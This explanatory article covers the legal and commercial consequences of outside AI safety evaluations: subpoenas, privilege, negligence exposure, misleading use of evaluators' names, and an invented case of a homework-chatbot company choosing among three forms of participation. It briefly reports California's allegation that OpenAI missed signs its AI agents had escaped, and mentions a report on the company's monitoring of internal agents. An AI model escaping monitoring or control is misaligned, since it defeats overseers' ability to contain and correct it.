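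Curi reported in the earlier article that the FTC also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations. Her source did not name them, but an evaluator that had worked inside one of the companies would be an obvious one to ask for evidence.

A confidentiality agreement does not protect a document from a valid subpoena, and OpenAI accepts this in its terms for researchers. An opponent in a lawsuit can also ask for the company's copy. For example, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, California could ask for the 61-page report that METR and Redwood Research wrote about the company's monitoring, including the unpublished parts. A judge might limit who could read it, but the redactions in the published account would not bind the court.

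The main exception is legal privilege, which protects confidential communication between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A company that shows its lawyer's advice to an evaluator will usually lose this protection, because the advice is no longer confidential. American law separately protects material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. A company can sometimes share this material without losing the protection, but the protection rarely covers routine safety tests. The court in the Capital One case refused to protect a report partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons even without a lawsuit.

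Companies can avoid most problems with legal privilege by keeping legal advice out of the files they share. That should rarely hamper an evaluation, since evaluators need the test results and incident logs much more than a lawyer's opinion of them. Sending the logs to a lawyer first would not make them privileged.

### A known fault that nobody repairs

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to show that a company owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused the harm. Companies often argue that they could not have foreseen the danger, but that argument is much weaker if an evaluator described the danger in a report six months earlier.

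American judges sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If B is less than P × L, a company that skips the precaution looks careless. Suppose an evaluator reports a fault that has a 2% chance of causing $50 million of harm over the next year, and the repair would cost $200,000. The expected loss is $1 million, five times the cost of the repair.

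Real estimates are never this precise, and a company may have good reasons to wait. For instance, it could switch off the affected feature while it works on a better repair, and record its reasons. The injured person must also connect the fault to the injury. A report about poor monitoring of internal agents would do little to help someone injured by following a chatbot's bad medical advice.

Plaintiffs already use warnings in this way. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who says she reported a dangerous user to OpenAI. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the user's account. Her claims include negligence and failure to warn. In another suit, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside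 the company. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* reports that two of the ten counts in that suit are for negligence.

A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to invite evaluators at all, since they create a written record of its faults. That record is a serious drawback, but not knowing about a fault is a poor defence, because courts also ask what a company should have known. California accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. As outside testing becomes more common, refusing it may begin to look careless.

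A company that has had an accident should not delay repairs for fear of a lawsuit, because American courts generally do not allow plaintiffs to use repairs made after an injury as proof of negligence.

### What the company gains

Early warning is the most useful thing a company gets. Fixing a gap in monitoring before an agent exploits it is much cheaper than dealing with a break-in, and the company can often fix the gap before outsiders hear of it.

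An evaluation can also be evidence that a company took care. When California sued, OpenAI's spokesperson listed the publication of independent reports among the steps the company had taken since the Hugging Face incident. A report from before an incident would be better evidence if the company had acted on it, but it would damage a company that had read it and done nothing.

Customers and regulators may trust a company more if outsiders have examined it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for defence and health, so that taking part would help a company win contracts. Insurance is a less certain benefit. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the insurance industry might be able to cover. A good evaluation might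 lower the premium for ordinary risks, but it would not make a catastrophe of that size insurable.

Companies that take part early also influence how evaluators work. They can explain why a test gives misleading results for their product and correct factual mistakes before publication. This improves the tests, though methods that evaluators develop with two or three large companies may suit those companies better than their smaller rivals.

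### When taking part looks like approval

A company can tell customers that a respected evaluator has examined its model and leave out what the evaluator found. Charnock and colleagues warn that even just saying a review took place could create a false sense of security.

Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version, use and setting that the evaluator examined, rather than apply it to the whole developer or a product's brand. If an evaluator found that version 3 of a tutoring chatbot responded well to distressed teenagers in English, the company could not cite that finding to promote version 4, or the same version in Spanish. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer held.

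Selective quotation is harder to prevent. Anthropic could truthfully advertise METR's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low while leaving out METR's doubts about the early warning threshold.

Evaluators can protect themselves by requiring the company to get their permission before using their name in marketing, and by keeping the right to publicly correct a misleading quotation. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, advertisers should disclose a connection with an endorser if customers would not expect it and it might affect how much they trust the endorsement. A company that pays its evaluator and then quotes the evaluator's praise should therefore disclose the payment.

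### One company and three offers

Suppose a company called Fernlea makes a homework chatbot that two million teenagers use. A nonprofit that rates such products offers it three ways to take part. Fernlea could send an engineer to the nonprofit's advisory board, give the rating programme $300,000 in three yearly payments, or sign an access agreement that opens its safety filter and unreleased versions of the chatbot to the nonprofit. The agreement would require Fernlea to publish a reply to each serious finding within 30 days and allow a retest.

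The terms in the table are invented too. Real agreements vary, and the contract excerpts OpenAI has published do not include a notice period.

| | Advisory seat | Programme grant | Access agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Fernlea gives up | A few days of an engineer's time and the use of its name | $100,000 a year, with no say over the tests | Staff time, secrecy about its filter and the power to block a critical report |
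| What it can withdraw | Its engineer and its name | Payments it has not yet made | Future access, but not what the evaluator has already learned |
| Notice | None | 90 days before the next payment | 60 days |
| What the public would learn if it left | That its name had gone from the list of advisers, probably without a reason | That the payments had stopped, if the evaluator publishes its funders | The date it left, and which findings it had not resolved |

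In March, the evaluator finds that the chatbot fails to suggest a crisis line in 12 of 100 long test conversations with a user who seems suicidal.

If Fernlea has only the advisory seat, its engineer may hear about the result early, depending on what the board discusses. Fernlea has no duty to respond, and it could resign the same day without most parents noticing.

If Fernlea has given the grant, it learns of the problem when everyone else does. It could withhold the next payment, though this would look like punishment if the evaluator published the date. The evaluator would lose $100,000, but Fernlea could not stop the report.

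Under the access agreement, the evaluator can also look for the cause. It finds that the safety filter reads only the last 40 messages, so it misses a warning sign from earlier in the conversation. Fernlea replies within 30 days and promises to fix the filter by May 1. If Fernlea gives notice on April 10 to end the agreement, the agreement continues until June 9, so the evaluator has more than five weeks to test the fix.

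Fernlea might refuse terms this strict. Charnock and colleagues mention a compromise in which a company can block publication of the findings, but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. This is better than a silent exit, although parents would not learn what the assessment found.

If Fernlea left, it would still have obligations because of what it had learned. If a child was harmed after a long conversation, the family's lawyer could ask for the March report, and Fernlea could not lawfully destroy the report once it expected a lawsuit. It would also have to take "independently tested" off its website if customers would think this described the current product.

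The access agreement requires the most from Fernlea, but it is the only one of the three through which the company would learn why its filter failed. Fernlea could still refuse to make the repair, but it would have to say so in its published reply, and schools could then decide whether to keep using the chatbot.
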